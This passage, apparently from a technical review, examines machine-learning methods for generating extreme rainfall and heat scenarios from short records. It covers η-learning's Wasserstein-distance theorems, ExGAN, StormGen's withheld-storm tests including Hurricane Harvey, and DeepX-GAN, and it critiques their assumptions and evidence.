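Some rain gauges have records much longer than 25 years and could supply these statistics, but a gauge measures rain at one point, while the observable in these experiments is the peak over a whole region. If the region behaved like 100 independent places, the chance that at least one of them exceeded its own 100-year rainfall in a given year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, so a once-a-century storm for Memphis would be an ordinary yearly maximum for the region. A user with one long gauge record would do better to change the observable to the rain in the cell above that gauge, and would still have to convert the point measurements to cell averages.

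Theory can suggest the form of a tail, but choosing between the candidates still takes data. Chang and Sapsis note that researchers have long modelled rainfall amounts with α-stable distributions (this α is unrelated to the one in the sensitivity test), and sea levels with the kind of distribution that extreme value theory predicts for maxima. The tails of these families can differ widely. Apart from the bell curve, every α-stable distribution has a tail as heavy as that of a GEV with a shape above 0.5. Far out in such a tail, an event ten times rarer brings more than three times as much rain, compared with about 1.5 times as much for a shape of 0.179.

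A third source is unlabelled data, meaning detailed maps with no matching coarse map. They can't serve as training pairs, but their peak values can still form a distribution. Satellite or radar archives might be used this way, although a 25-year archive would lack the rarest extremes, like any other record of that length.

Simulations can supply many more years of weather than the record. Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, generated 10,560 years with ACE2, an AI climate emulator trained on ERA5. From each of 12 starting dates, they ran it 40 times through 22 years of sea temperatures and other conditions. As they added years, the maxima in individual grid cells of the mainland United States rose above anything in the 83 years of ERA5.

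With so many years of data, Paciorek and Cooley could measure how much rain fell once in 1,000 years and compare it with a fitted curve's prediction. A GEV fitted to yearly maxima, the most common choice in practice, gave estimates that were far too high, especially in the wettest cells. A curve fitted only to the 499 wettest days matched the data well. The estimated shape parameter fell as they restricted the fit to rarer days. With 499 days, it was negative in 56% of the cells, which implies an upper limit to the rain there. Earlier studies had generally found positive shapes. Paciorek and Cooley suggest that those studies may have included days that were not extreme enough because their records were short. If that is right, a GEV fitted to all 9,044 daily peaks, including those from ordinary days, estimates the far tail poorly.

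Their other explanation is that the emulator may have a lighter tail than the real atmosphere, which they consider difficult or impossible to check for the most extreme events. The concern is reasonable because AI weather models trained on ERA5 have underestimated many records. The emulator's cells are also 1° wide, about ten times the width of those in the η-learning maps, and averaging over such an area removes the sharpest peaks. Even with 10,560 years, the standard error for very rare rainfall was often a substantial share of the estimate, though generally below 15%. At 15%, the range within two standard errors of a 20 cm estimate is 14 to 26 cm.

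Physical climate models don't share the emulator's training problem, but simulating thousands of years with one takes a lot of computing. Rare event sampling needs less because it concentrates on simulations that are heading towards an extreme. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues published an AI-assisted version in August 2026, according to the University of Chicago. If a method like this produced reliable tail statistics at a fine enough scale, η-learning could use them without detailed maps that match its coarse ones.

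### A fixed distribution in a warming climate

If the user combines these sources into one fixed distribution, it leaves out any change in rainfall over time. Wu, Jiang and Sharma (2025), in *Predicting extreme precipitation events using machine learning techniques*, write that extreme rainfall has become more frequent and more intense in recent decades. A distribution built from 25 years of changing weather mixes those years together, so it may not fit any of them exactly, and it is out of date by the time a city finishes building a drain.

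Small changes in the distribution have large effects on rare events. At the imaginary gauge with a shape of 0.1, the 100-year rainfall is 177 mm. If the location and scale both rise by 10% and the shape stays the same, every quantile rises by 10%. The new 100-year rainfall is about 195 mm, and 177 mm now has a return period of about 60 years.

The term "100-year event" is also harder to interpret when the odds change every year. If the yearly chance stays at 1%, a structure that has to last 50 years has a 39% chance of facing at least one such event. If the yearly chance climbs steadily from 1% to 2% over those 50 years, that rises to about 53%.

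Statisticians can let the parameters depend on time or on global temperature, as NOAA does with the location and scale in its Montana pilot. Paciorek and Cooley suggest running emulators under several climate scenarios as well, but they warn that an emulator trained on one period may not work in conditions it was not trained on. Wood and Matthews (2026) still list the probability of rare events in a changing climate as an open question in *How can AI tools be used to explore unprecedented future climate*.

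A user of η-learning could supply a reference distribution for 2060 instead of one for the past. That would change the size and frequency of the peaks, but the training pairs would still show how coarse patterns turned into detailed ones in the climate of 1999. The coarse maps would also need to come from a simulation of the future, because otherwise the network would add future amounts of rain to past weather.

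### Generators that estimate their own tails

η-learning takes its tail from outside. Other researchers have built the extrapolation into the generator itself. An early example is ExGAN, which Bhatia, Jain and Hooi (2021), in *ExGAN*, tested on US rainfall. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into maps, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those maps from real ones, which pushes the generator to make them more convincing.

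A standard GAN mostly produces ordinary days because those make up most of its training data. Bhatia and colleagues therefore shifted the training data towards the extremes in steps. They trained a GAN on daily maps from 2010 to 2016, kept the wettest 75% of the real maps, and replaced the rest with the wettest maps the GAN generated. Then they trained the GAN again on the new collection. After ten rounds, only the wettest 5.6% (0.75¹⁰) of the real maps remained.

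Next, they fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a close relative of the GEV that describes how far values exceed a high threshold, to the total rainfall on each map in the final collection. They then trained a generator that takes a desired total as an input, and penalised it when its maps missed that total. To request a 100-year event, a user sets the daily probability to 1 in 36,500. The collection represents only the wettest 5.6% of days, so the equivalent probability within the collection is about 1 in 2,055. The fitted curve converts this probability into a rainfall total, and the generator produces a map with roughly that total.

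The rainfall totals in ExGAN's maps differed from the requested totals by 3.1% on average. On unusually wet days from 2017 to 2020, which were not in its training data, ExGAN reproduced the real maps with an error of 0.0172 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.0292 for an ordinary GAN. ExGAN took about 0.002 seconds to generate 100 maps at any rarity, while the ordinary GAN failed to produce a single 1-in-1,000-day map in an hour.

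These tests show that ExGAN can generate maps with a requested rainfall total, but not that the total is right for the requested rarity. The training data covered seven years, and the rarest level tested was 1 in 10,000 days, about once in 27 years. By the last round, about 94% of the maps in the collection were synthetic, so the curve that assigns a rarity to each total depended heavily on the GAN's output. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that the realism of GANs "comes at the cost of theoretical guarantees".

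More recent methods make their assumptions about the tail explicit. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) reviews many of these methods and explains that without such assumptions, a flexible model behaves arbitrarily where there are no data. Even the choice of random input affects the tail. A standard GAN fed with uniform random numbers can't exceed a fixed limit, and one fed with normally distributed noise produces only light tails, whatever the data look like.

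The review describes a general method that models how much it rains at each place separately from how rainfall at different places is related. The first step is to convert each place's rainfall to a common scale of rarity. On one such scale, the amount that a place exceeds on 1 day in 100 becomes 100, whether that is 40 mm in a dry town or 90 mm on the coast. Each day is then a list of rarity values, which the researcher splits into an overall size and a pattern of proportions. A day with values of 100 in one city and 50 in another has a size of 150 and a pattern of two-thirds to one-third.

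The extrapolation happens at this stage. A common assumption is that the pattern no longer depends on the size once the size is large enough. The generator can then learn patterns from moderately extreme days and combine them with sizes larger than any in the data. Multiplying the example by ten gives values of 1,000 and 500. The last step uses a tail fitted for each place to convert these values back to millimetres, giving a 1-in-1,000-day amount in one city and a 1-in-500-day amount in the other.

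This is more principled than relying on a network's extrapolation, but the last step still requires a tail for every place, and with a short record each tail is as uncertain as the 100-year estimate above. The pattern assumption can also fail. If the most violent storms are more local than moderate ones, two distant cities may often have heavy rain on the same day but almost never extreme rain together. Enlarging the moderate pattern would then produce extreme rain in both at once. Engelke and colleagues describe other versions of the method for this case, but the researcher must choose between them using the few extreme days available. They also warn that methods which correct only the rainfall amounts at each place are not guaranteed to get the joint behaviour right.

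### Training against several plausible tails

Chang and Sapsis propose a different remedy for η-learning, which they have not yet tested. Instead of one reference distribution, the user would supply a set of plausible ones, and training would take all of them into account, either by weighting them or by guarding against the worst case. One simple worst-case version of the loss would be

$$\text{pair error}+\lambda\max_{\nu\in\mathcal A}W_1(\nu_\phi,\nu)$$

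where 𝒜 is the set of plausible distributions and ν<sub>φ</sub> is the distribution of the network's peaks.

The worst case in this formula is the largest mismatch, not the largest storm. For shapes of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the imaginary gauge has 100-year amounts of 152, 177 and 211 mm. The value that minimizes the largest distance from these three is the midpoint of the extremes, about 181 mm. A network trained this way would therefore produce amounts near the middle of the range, and a planner who wanted protection against the heaviest plausible tail would get a storm 30 mm too small. Giving heavier tails more weight would avoid this. So would training a separate network for each tail and showing the planner all the results, which would also show how much of each storm's size came from the assumed tail.

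## What the method cannot determine about a storm

Even with a perfect reference distribution, a network can produce peaks of the right size at the right frequency but put them on the wrong days or in the wrong places. Chang and Sapsis prove that a close enough match to the true distribution leads to the right peak for each day, but they assume that errors on extreme days don't cancel out, which training doesn't enforce. In their toy problem, 20 networks with well-matched statistics put the same hidden peak in widely different places.

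### When matching the statistics gives the right answers

Theorem 6 applies to the same kind of model as Theorem 4, one that does well where it has examples and badly where it has none. If the distribution of the model's peaks converges to the distribution of the true peaks, the chance that an individual peak is wrong by more than any fixed amount shrinks to zero.

This holds under three conditions. The net error on ordinary days must be at most a share C of the net error on extreme days, with C below 1, as in Theorem 4. If overestimates and underestimates both count as positive, the total for ordinary days must be at most D times the total for extreme days, where D can be any fixed number. The last condition, Assumption 5, limits how far errors on extreme days can cancel:

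$$\int_E|\hat y-y|\,d\mu\;\le\;K\left|\int_E(\hat y-y)\,d\mu\right|$$

K is a fixed number of at least 1. If the model underestimates rainfall on every extreme day, no errors cancel and K = 1 is enough. If it is 90 mm too low on one extreme day and 70 mm too high on another that is equally likely, the absolute errors add up to 160 mm but the net error is 20 mm, so K has to be at least 8.

Together, the conditions give

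$$\text{average error}\;\le\;\frac{K(1+D)}{1-C}\,W_1$$

If C and D are both 0.5 and K is 1, the factor is 3, so a Wasserstein distance of 0.2 mm would guarantee an average error of at most 0.6 mm. If K is 8, that limit rises to 4.8 mm.

Assumption 5 is reasonable for the baseline, which underestimates nearly all extremes. But η-learning removes that shared underestimate, and the remaining errors can be positive or negative. Suppose the true peaks on two days are 200 and 300 mm, and the network produces 300 and 200 mm. The two distributions are identical, so the Wasserstein distance is zero, yet each peak is wrong by 100 mm. The net error is also zero, and no value of K satisfies the assumption.

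When the distributions match exactly, making Assumption 5 amounts to assuming that the network is right on extreme days. Identical distributions have the same mean, so the net error over all days is zero. Because C is below 1, the net error on extreme days must also be zero, and Assumption 5 then rules out any error at all on those days.

Enforcing the condition would require training on the true peaks of particular extreme days, but the loss uses only undated values. Chang and Sapsis accept that the condition can be hard to impose, and write that without it the network's extremes are only "distributionally calibrated candidate extremes".

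### How closely the distance follows the error

Theorem 7 also concerns the baseline type of model, and it is the main theoretical reason for choosing the Wasserstein distance. Under the same conditions,

$$\frac{1-C}{K}\int_E|\hat y-y|\,d\mu\;\le\;W_1\;\le\;(1+D)\int_E|\hat y-y|\,d\mu$$

The distance therefore stays within fixed factors of the error on extreme days. The upper limit holds because moving each day's probability from the predicted peak to the true one is one way to turn the first distribution into the second, and the distance is set by the way that requires the least movement. In the earlier straight-line example with a hidden 300 mm bump, C and D are zero and K is 1, so both limits equal 1 mm. Chang and Sapsis also looked at versions of the distance that give large gaps more weight, but could not find matching upper and lower limits.

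Of the three theorems, only Theorem 9 deals with the η-learning model itself. It assumes that the reference distribution is the true one and that errors on extreme days nearly all go in the same direction, so that K approaches 1. It also assumes that on ordinary days the baseline's errors add at most ε₁ to the overall average, and the η-learning model's departures from the baseline add at most ε₂. Writing ŷ<sub>η</sub> for the η-learning model's peaks, the result is

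$$\left|\,W_1-\int_E|\hat y_\eta-y|\,d\mu\,\right|\;\le\;\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$$

Reducing the Wasserstein distance then reduces the error on extreme days, but only down to a level that depends on the ordinary days. That level is high when extreme days are rare. In the rainfall record, 1.1% of days have peaks above 150 mm. If ε₁ and ε₂ add up to 1 mm, a network with a distance of zero could still be wrong by an average of 1/0.011, or about 91 mm, on those days.

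All these results are about peaks, so a network could get the peak right every day and still be wrong in the other 12,799 cells of the map. Extending the results to whole maps would require an observable that always takes very different values for very different maps. Chang and Sapsis note that a single number generally can't do this when the state has many components.

### Twenty networks and one hidden hill

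Chang and Sapsis tested λ on a toy landscape that shows how large the remaining uncertainty can be. The 100 training points miss one narrow hill. Each of the two input coordinates follows a bell curve with a variance of 10, so inputs near the centre of the plane are the most common. The reference distribution comes from a million points on the true landscape, so it includes the effect of the hill. The baseline fits the landscape well near the training points but leaves the hill out.

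Chang and Sapsis trained 20 η-learning networks on the same points, changing only the random starting weights, and recorded where each network's prediction peaked. The true peak is at (2.02, −2.02). The average of the 20 predicted locations is (−0.113, −0.461), about 2.6 units away, and the root-mean-square distance of the predictions from that average is 3.992.

Combining the scatter with the offset puts a typical predicted peak about 4.8 units from the true one:

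$$\sqrt{3.992^2+2.64^2}\approx 4.8$$

By the same measure, a point drawn at random from the input distribution would be about 5.3 units away, so the networks located the hill only slightly better than chance. Always guessing the centre of the plane would have given an error of 2.86. Yet Chang and Sapsis report that the networks' predictions stayed accurate near the training points and their height distributions stayed consistent with the reference.

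These results are compatible because the penalty only requires the right share of inputs to produce large outputs, and those inputs can come from any region without training points. The size of the hill can also change, because inputs become rarer away from the centre. A false hill 5 units out would have to cover about 2.3 times as much area as one at the true location to produce large outputs equally often.

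Chang and Sapsis also prove a version of Theorem 6 for networks with random starting weights. If the conditions hold and the average Wasserstein distance shrinks to zero, all the networks converge to the true landscape. Networks that match the statistics but differ this much on the hill can't all satisfy the conditions with small constants.

### Two quantities behind one number

In a second toy problem, the network has two outputs. The first, u₁, is the same landscape with its hidden hill. The second, u₂, is a gentle wave that never goes above 0.1 or below −0.1. The observable combines them:

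$$g=2|u_1|+\tfrac12|u_2|$$

An observable of 0.6 could come from u₁ = 0.3 and u₂ = 0, or from u₁ = 0.2 and u₂ = 0.4. It could also come from u₁ = −0.3, which would be a hole in the landscape instead of a hill. In the true system, u₂ never contributes more than 0.05, so large values of the observable always come from u₁. But the penalty doesn't enforce this, so where there are no training points the network can make up part of the total with an unrealistic u₂.

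The networks again matched the distribution of the observable. Their landscapes were more distorted than in the first problem, especially in u₁, and three more networks produced different shapes. Chang and Sapsis attribute this to errors in one output partly offsetting errors in the other.

A severity score that combines rain and wind could create the same ambiguity for a planner. A violent windstorm with moderate rain could have the same score as a cloudburst in still air, although the windstorm threatens power lines and the cloudburst threatens drains.

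### A storm's location, cause and duration

A rainfall network receives more information than the toy networks. The 128 exact rainfall values in the coarse map provide good evidence about whether the rain is near Dallas or Atlanta, but much less about which wet days should become extreme, which cell should hold the peak and how far the heavy rain should spread. The sample rain maps show errors of this kind, with some extremes misplaced and one on a day that had none. Chang and Sapsis report multiple networks only for the toy problems, so it is unclear how much the outputs of independently trained rainfall networks would differ.

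The method also cannot determine what kind of weather system causes a storm. A hurricane, a cluster of thunderstorms and a slow-moving front can all produce a peak of 200 mm, and a distribution of peaks doesn't distinguish between them. The network learns the spatial pattern of heavy rain from 180 days between January and June, so it may give an autumn hurricane the rain pattern of a spring thunderstorm. A hurricane can also bring a storm surge and damaging wind, which a plan based on the rain map alone would leave out.

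Chu lists duration among the characteristics that the method maps, but the published rainfall experiments don't model it. The network sharpens each day's coarse map without information about the day before or after. In the first experiment, the coarse maps come from real days, so a three-day storm appears as three wet coarse maps, but nothing in the loss prevents the detailed storm from jumping to another cell or changing strength implausibly from one day to the next. In the flow-matching experiment, the generator draws each coarse map independently, so the maps don't form a sequence.

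The maps probably hold daily totals, which would also not show how the rain was spread within the day. A total of 150 mm could fall in two hours, at 75 mm an hour, or over 24 hours, at about 6 mm an hour. A drain that easily handles the steady rain could overflow in the short burst.

These gaps come more from the experiments than from the general method, since Chang and Sapsis allow the output to be a sequence of states. A user could train on several days of maps at once and choose the highest three-day rainfall as the observable. They would also need reference statistics for three-day rainfall.

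### Disagreement as information

Chang and Sapsis treat the disagreement between networks as a measure of the uncertainty that remains after the statistics match. They propose training many η-learning networks and grouping the extremes these networks generate by location, time or spatial pattern. Researchers would then choose representative cases and run detailed simulations or experiments to find out whether such extremes can occur. The results would become new training data.

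In the toy problem, this would mean measuring the true height at each of the 20 proposed peaks. A hit would reveal the hidden hill, and a miss would add a training point that makes later networks less likely to put a hill there. The procedure could also help active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next simulation to run. Chang and Sapsis note that active learning needs a few extremes to start from and otherwise has to search at random. Their paper proposes this use of the networks but doesn't test it.

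A candidate rainfall scenario is hard to check with a weather model because the model needs wind, temperature and humidity to start from, and the coarse rain maps contain none of these. Researchers could take them from a reanalysis for a real day between 1999 and 2023, but an invented coarse map has no matching atmospheric data.

They would also have to choose which candidates are worth simulating in full. The AI-assisted rare event sampling that the University of Chicago described involves a similar choice. Robin Noyelle, a climate scientist at ETH Zurich, told Physics World that selecting the best candidates for full simulation has always been difficult. Researchers interested in hot summers, for example, selected simulations by temperature, but this approach fails for short-lived extremes. Ranking η-learning's storms by peak rainfall could have the same problem.

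The share of networks that agree on a location is not a probability. If 5 out of 20 networks place a storm over Memphis, the chance of a storm there isn't necessarily 25%, because the networks have the same data and design and could all make the same error. Averaging their maps would bring back the blurring that η-learning is meant to avoid. If each of 20 maps has a 300 mm peak in a different cell and almost no rain elsewhere, the average map peaks at about 15 mm.

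### More observables and physical limits

Further constraints could rule out some candidates before anyone runs a simulation. For example, the method could apply a separate Wasserstein penalty to each of several observables, such as the peak and average rainfall of each map. The computation required grows only in proportion to the number of observables, but separate penalties don't control which values occur together.

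Suppose one real day has a peak of 100 mm and an average of 10 mm, and another has a peak of 300 mm and an average of 30 mm. A network that swapped the two averages would still satisfy both penalties perfectly. For such cases, Chang and Sapsis suggest the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares many weighted sums of the observables. For example, adding ten times the average to the peak gives 200 and 600 mm for the real days, but 400 mm for both of the network's days. The distance for that sum is 200 mm, so the penalty would detect the wrong pairing.

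However, each new observable needs its own reference statistics, and a short record contains even less information about how several extremes occur together than about any one of them.

Chang and Sapsis also suggest adding conservation laws and constraints in space and time. For rain, a natural conservation law is the water budget. A storm can't drop more water than the air already holds, plus what evaporates into it and what the wind carries in. Applying that limit would require humidity and wind data, which the present network doesn't use. A spatial constraint could be simpler, such as reference statistics for rain over one city or river basin.

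Constraints in time need training pairs that stay in step, which a climate model's maps and the real weather don't. Researchers can get around this by nudging, which means continually pulling a model x towards a record of real weather y:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=G(x)-\frac{x-y}{\tau}$$

G is the model's own rule for how the weather changes, and τ here is a time, not the tail cutoff. If the model is 3°C too warm and τ is 6 hours, nudging cools it at 0.5°C an hour. The larger τ is, the less closely nudging holds the model to the record and the more its weather depends on G.

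Sapsis's group and Google Research used this technique in *DySCo* (Stamatelopoulos, Wang and colleagues, August 2026). They nudged a low-compute statistical imitation of a climate model to create matched pairs, then trained a network to turn daily maps with 1.5° cells into two-hourly maps with 0.25° cells. They report that the detailed weather follows the climate model's own sequence more closely than other methods' output does, with comparable statistics. The network covers summer temperature, humidity, wind speed and air pressure over the mainland United States, but not rain.

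### Using signs of instability

In chaotic flows, extremes often arise when the flow passes through an unstable state, in which small disturbances grow quickly. A September 2026 paper from Sapsis's group, *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* (Thiel, Bello-Rivas and colleagues), measures that growth and gives it to a network as an extra input. It doesn't use η-learning.

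The method starts with a cheap, inaccurate model of a flow and a short run of an accurate one.

1. Nudge the cheap model towards the accurate run, so that the two stay in step.
2. Run several copies of the nudged model with small random disturbances. Where the flow is unstable, the copies drift apart.
3. Summarise the copies in a few numbers. In the main experiment there are four: the average strength of the flow in each of two layers, and how much the copies differ in each.
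4. Use a small network to convert these numbers into adjustments to the main network, which corrects the cheap model's output.

The adjustment changes each internal value h of the main network to (1 + γ)h + β, where the small network chooses γ and β. For example, if γ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.7. Thiel and colleagues prove that, for small disturbances, the spread of the copies approximately reflects the same growth that defines the instability, so this growth doesn't have to be calculated from the model's equations.

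Their main test is an idealised two-layer atmosphere flowing over seven bumps, which produce extremes in particular places. The accurate model has a grid of 128 by 128 cells, and the cheap one has 24 by 24. They trained the network on 50 time units and tested it on 50,000. For comparison, they trained the same main network without the extra input, once on the short run and once on a run 20 times longer:

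| Error, lower is better | Short run, no extra input | Short run, extra input | Long run, no extra input |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often extremes occur | 0.121 | 0.072 | 0.117 |
| How much area they cover | 0.0157 | 0.0105 | 0.0120 |
| Overall distribution (KL divergence) | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.004 |

The first row shows the difference in the share of time that the flow exceeds a threshold anywhere, averaged over three thresholds and both layers. The extra input reduced this error by about 40%, to nearly 40% below the error of the network trained on 20 times more data. But the network trained on the long run still matched the overall distribution far better.

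The extra input reduced the error in frequency only at the two lower thresholds. At the highest threshold, it increased that error from 0.053 to 0.067, although the error in the area of the extremes fell at all three.

Thiel and colleagues ran several controls to test what the extra input contributes. The frequency error was 0.074 when they used the direction in which the copies spread apart most and 0.180 when they used a random direction, which supports the idea that the copies carry useful information about the flow. Other controls make the role of instability less clear. The frequency error was 0.080 with only the average strength of the flow as extra input, but 0.389 with only the differences between copies, which are the most direct sign of instability. Using both worked best, especially for the area of extremes, where the error was 0.010 with both and 0.033 with the average alone.

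After training, the network no longer has the copies, so it uses variation over time in place of differences between them. It receives the average and variability of the low-compute model's flow over the latest 32 time steps. The network therefore takes little compute to run, but variation over time measures instability only indirectly.

In a smaller test on a chaotic system with three variables, the error in how often the most unstable variable exceeded the 99th percentile fell from 0.0056 to 0.0041, but the standard errors were 0.0017 and 0.0016, and the lower figure came from the best of several settings. Thiel and colleagues have not tested the method on rainfall. Doing so would require a weather model that researchers can nudge and disturb, whereas η-learning's rainfall network works from separate daily maps.

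## How other generators were tested on storms they had not seen

In a withheld-storm test, researchers remove a past storm from the training data and see whether the model still generates something like it. They can also simulate a thousand years of climate, train a model on a few decades of it and compare the model's output with the rest. Without either test, they have no unseen storm to compare with the generated ones, so they can check only whether the generated storms have the physical and statistical properties of real ones.

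η-learning's rainfall experiments were a partial withheld-storm test, because the training left out most storms' detailed maps but included their peaks. Three other generators described in 2026 faced different tests. StormGen had to continue severe storms after training only on milder ones. DeepX-GAN had to match 660 years of simulated heat after training on 36. PrecipHENS had to produce winters with realistic rain and river flows.

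### What a withheld storm can test

If researchers split an archive of storms at random into training and test sets, both will probably contain similarly severe storms. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* that a good score then doesn't show that the model can go beyond its examples. A stricter test removes every storm above a set severity from the training data. Researchers also have to remove all parts of each storm. If they cut a three-day storm into overlapping windows and leave one window in the training data, the model has already seen much of the storm it is tested on.

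A model can also receive information about a storm after training. A model given the first hours of a hurricane, or asked for a storm lasting three days, has an easier task than one given only random numbers.

One simple test is whether the real rainfall falls within the range of the generated maps. *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* (2026) applies this test to two generators, CPMGEM and ParamDiffusion, which each produce many detailed rain maps for the same large-scale weather. Their ranges covered the reference rainfall much better than the single map drawn by another network. But some extremes still exceeded everything they generated, especially where heavy rain was concentrated in a small area. In one case, CPMGEM missed a patch of heavy rain that ParamDiffusion covered.

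A generator that produced totals from 10 to 1,000 mm for every storm would pass the check nearly every time because its range is so wide, but a planner couldn't use it to judge how likely 300 mm is. Testing only on extreme storms makes this problem worse because it doesn't count false alarms, as in the forecast tests that Biegert and colleagues examined.

Some generated storms have no matching real storm that was withheld from training. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model that can calculate how each starting value affects the outcome, and adjusted those values until the storm followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the US East Coast in 2012. Small changes were enough, and the new storm's central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's.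 They got similar results from four other Atlantic hurricanes.

The small size of the changes suggests that such a storm was possible, if the weather model is right. It doesn't show how often one would occur. Hakim and Agrawal also warn that the model can't resolve a hurricane's core and that they don't know how this affects the result.

### StormGen: the rest of a storm from its first hours

StormGen continues a storm that has already begun. A user supplies six hourly rain maps and a short description of the storm to generate: its duration, the total rain over the region, the highest rate it may reach and, optionally, how much of the region it covers. StormGen returns hourly maps for the rest of the storm. Running it again from the same six hours gives a different storm.

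Tsao and colleagues at Duke University developed their generator with rainfall data from 2015 to 2024 for a square of southeast Texas about 384 km wide, which includes Houston. The data are one-hour-ahead forecasts from HRRR, an American weather model that takes in radar and other observations, rather than direct measurements. They yielded 389 storms, which the team split into 268 for training, 61 for validation and 60 for testing. Each grid cell covers about 9 square kilometres, compared with roughly 100 in the η-learning maps.

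One network first makes a best guess at the whole continuation, and a diffusion model then adds realistic variation. The diffusion model works with the square root of the hourly rainfall, which brings extreme values closer to ordinary ones. As in flow matching, training mixes this value z₀ with random noise ε, but with different weights:

$$z_s=\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi s}{2}\right)z_0+\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi s}{2}\right)\epsilon$$

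The noise level s runs from 0, which leaves the rain unchanged, to 1, which leaves only noise. A cell with 36 mm in an hour has a z₀ of 6. At s = 0.5, both weights are about 0.71, so a noise value of −1 gives a mixture of about 3.5. The network has to recover the original values from mixtures like this across the whole map and all future hours. Squaring the generated values turns them back into millimetres.

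StormGen handles all the hours together, whereas a model that predicts each hour from its prediction for the previous one can accumulate errors.

In a storm on 24 January 2023, average rain over the region was about 1 mm an hour at the end of the six-hour input. It peaked in the same hour in both the HRRR data, at 5.1 mm an hour, and StormGen's middle estimate, at 4.5 mm. But a user can tell StormGen how long and how intense the storm should be. When those settings come from the real storm, as the supplement explains, the error measures how well StormGen fills in a storm of known length and intensity, not how well it predicts one.

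Tsao and colleagues also compared StormGen with stochastic storm transposition, a common method in flood hydrology that moves real storms to new places within a region. They took the most severe 2% of reference storms and looked for a close match to each in three equal-sized sets of generated, observed and transposed storms. StormGen's storms matched about 45%, the observed storms 33%, and the transposed storms 3%. The uncertainty ranges for StormGen and the observed set overlap, so Tsao and colleagues conclude only that StormGen did as well as the observed storms.

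Each set contains 6,000 events, but the archive has only 389 storms. If the observed set comes from that archive, each storm appears in it about 15 times on average, and the 120 events in the most severe 2% include far fewer independent cases.

### Ninety-six withheld windows

For the harder test, Tsao and colleagues withheld the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and trained StormGen on the rest. They generated 32 continuations for each withheld storm, 3,072 in total. This time StormGen received each storm's initial rainfall and a general setting for extreme storms, defined from the training data, but not the storm's own duration or intensity.

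Many of the continuations went past the boundary, towards the longest and most intense of the withheld storms. For a typical withheld storm, 11 out of 32 continuations (34.4%) came within a factor of 1.25 of the real storm in both duration and peak intensity. If the real storm lasted 40 hours and peaked at 80 mm an hour, a match would last 32 to 50 hours and peak at 64 to 100 mm an hour. The share of matches varied from storm to storm but didn't fall steadily as storms became more severe.

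This is more direct evidence of extrapolation than η-learning's rainfall experiments provide, because StormGen didn't have the peaks of the withheld storms. It did have their opening rainfall and the setting for extreme storms, which helped. The boundary between training and withheld storms also applies to combinations of features, so the training data may have included long storms with moderate peaks and short storms with intense peaks. If so, StormGen may have had to combine familiar durations and peaks more than exceed either.

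The 96 withheld windows may not be 96 independent tests, because several could have come from the same storm. If each came from a different storm, the withheld set would make up a quarter of the archive, which is a broad definition of extreme.

The test's biggest weakness is that all the withheld storms were severe. Tsao and colleagues report that StormGen tends to make storms too long and too wet, a bias that could raise its score here. Running the same extreme setting on the opening hours of ordinary storms would show how often StormGen turns them into severe ones. A second check could measure how often the continuations of one withheld storm match a different withheld storm, since a high rate would mean that the opening rainfall has little effect on what StormGen generates.

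### Hurricane Harvey from one hour of rain

Tsao and colleagues gave StormGen only one hour of Hurricane Harvey's rainfall, from about the time the storm reached land in August 2017, and generated 64 continuations lasting 32 to 96 hours. The available HRRR record of Harvey runs for 71 hours before its first gap. Like the real storm, the generated ones brought rain in repeated bursts.

The researchers then looked at the first 24 hours over Greens Bayou and Halls Bayou, two neighbouring watersheds in the north of Houston that together cover 546 square kilometres:

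| Average rain over the watersheds in 24 hours | Depth | Volume of water |
|---|---|---|
| HRRR | 168 mm | 92 million m³ |
| StormGen, middle of the 64 continuations | 268 mm | 146 million m³ |
| StormGen, level with a 1-in-10 chance of being exceeded | about 460 mm | 251 million m³ |

The HRRR total lies within StormGen's range, but the middle estimate is 60% too high. Across the wider region, StormGen matched the area that received up to about 100 mm but overestimated the area that received the heaviest rain. The abstract describes Harvey's catchment totals as "successfully reconstructed", which overstates the accuracy given the 60% error.

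One storm isn't enough to tell whether the probabilities are right, since 168 mm of rain is compatible with many different forecasts. Only 28% of the 593 mm that fell on the watersheds over the 71 hours fell in the 24-hour window, so most of the flooding rain came later. The case still shows that a model without Harvey in its training data can generate a multi-day storm with enough rain to flood the city. The model overestimated the rain, unlike the AI weather models that underestimated records.

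There is no firm evidence yet that StormGen works outside southeast Texas. Tsao and colleagues write that it kept storms together for 24 hours in a second region, the Southern Great Plains, while the rain in NowcastNet, a leading short-range AI forecast model, drifted and faded after about six hours. But the fields and forecasts in the figure behind this claim are, according to its caption, "constructed examples" that don't establish measured skill.

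The researchers also tested floods by running storms through a model of the two watersheds and counting how many withheld flood responses had a close match in a small catalogue of storms. The introduction reports that adding generated storms to a catalogue of 12 raised the share with a match from 60% to 76%, but the results section gives an increase from 72.4% to 96.6%. According to the results section, the added storms were altered HRRR storms used in place of StormGen's output, so neither pair of numbers measures what StormGen itself would add.

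Tsao and colleagues recommend using StormGen's storms for stress tests, but say the storms' sizes and frequencies need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate a 100-year rainfall. The method also needs an archive of complete storms to learn from, which many places with short records lack.

### DeepX-GAN: 36 years against 660

A withheld-storm test uses known events, so it can't show much about how often still rarer ones should occur, but a very long simulation can. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling*, used such a simulation to test DeepX-GAN, which generates 30-day sequences of daily maximum temperature, not rainfall, over the Middle East, North Africa and surrounding areas.

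DeepX-GAN is a generative adversarial network, like ExGAN. Its designers added information about which places tend to have extreme heat at the same time. For places i and j, they calculate

$$\chi_{ij}=\frac{P(i\text{ and }j\text{ both extreme})}{P(i\text{ extreme})}$$

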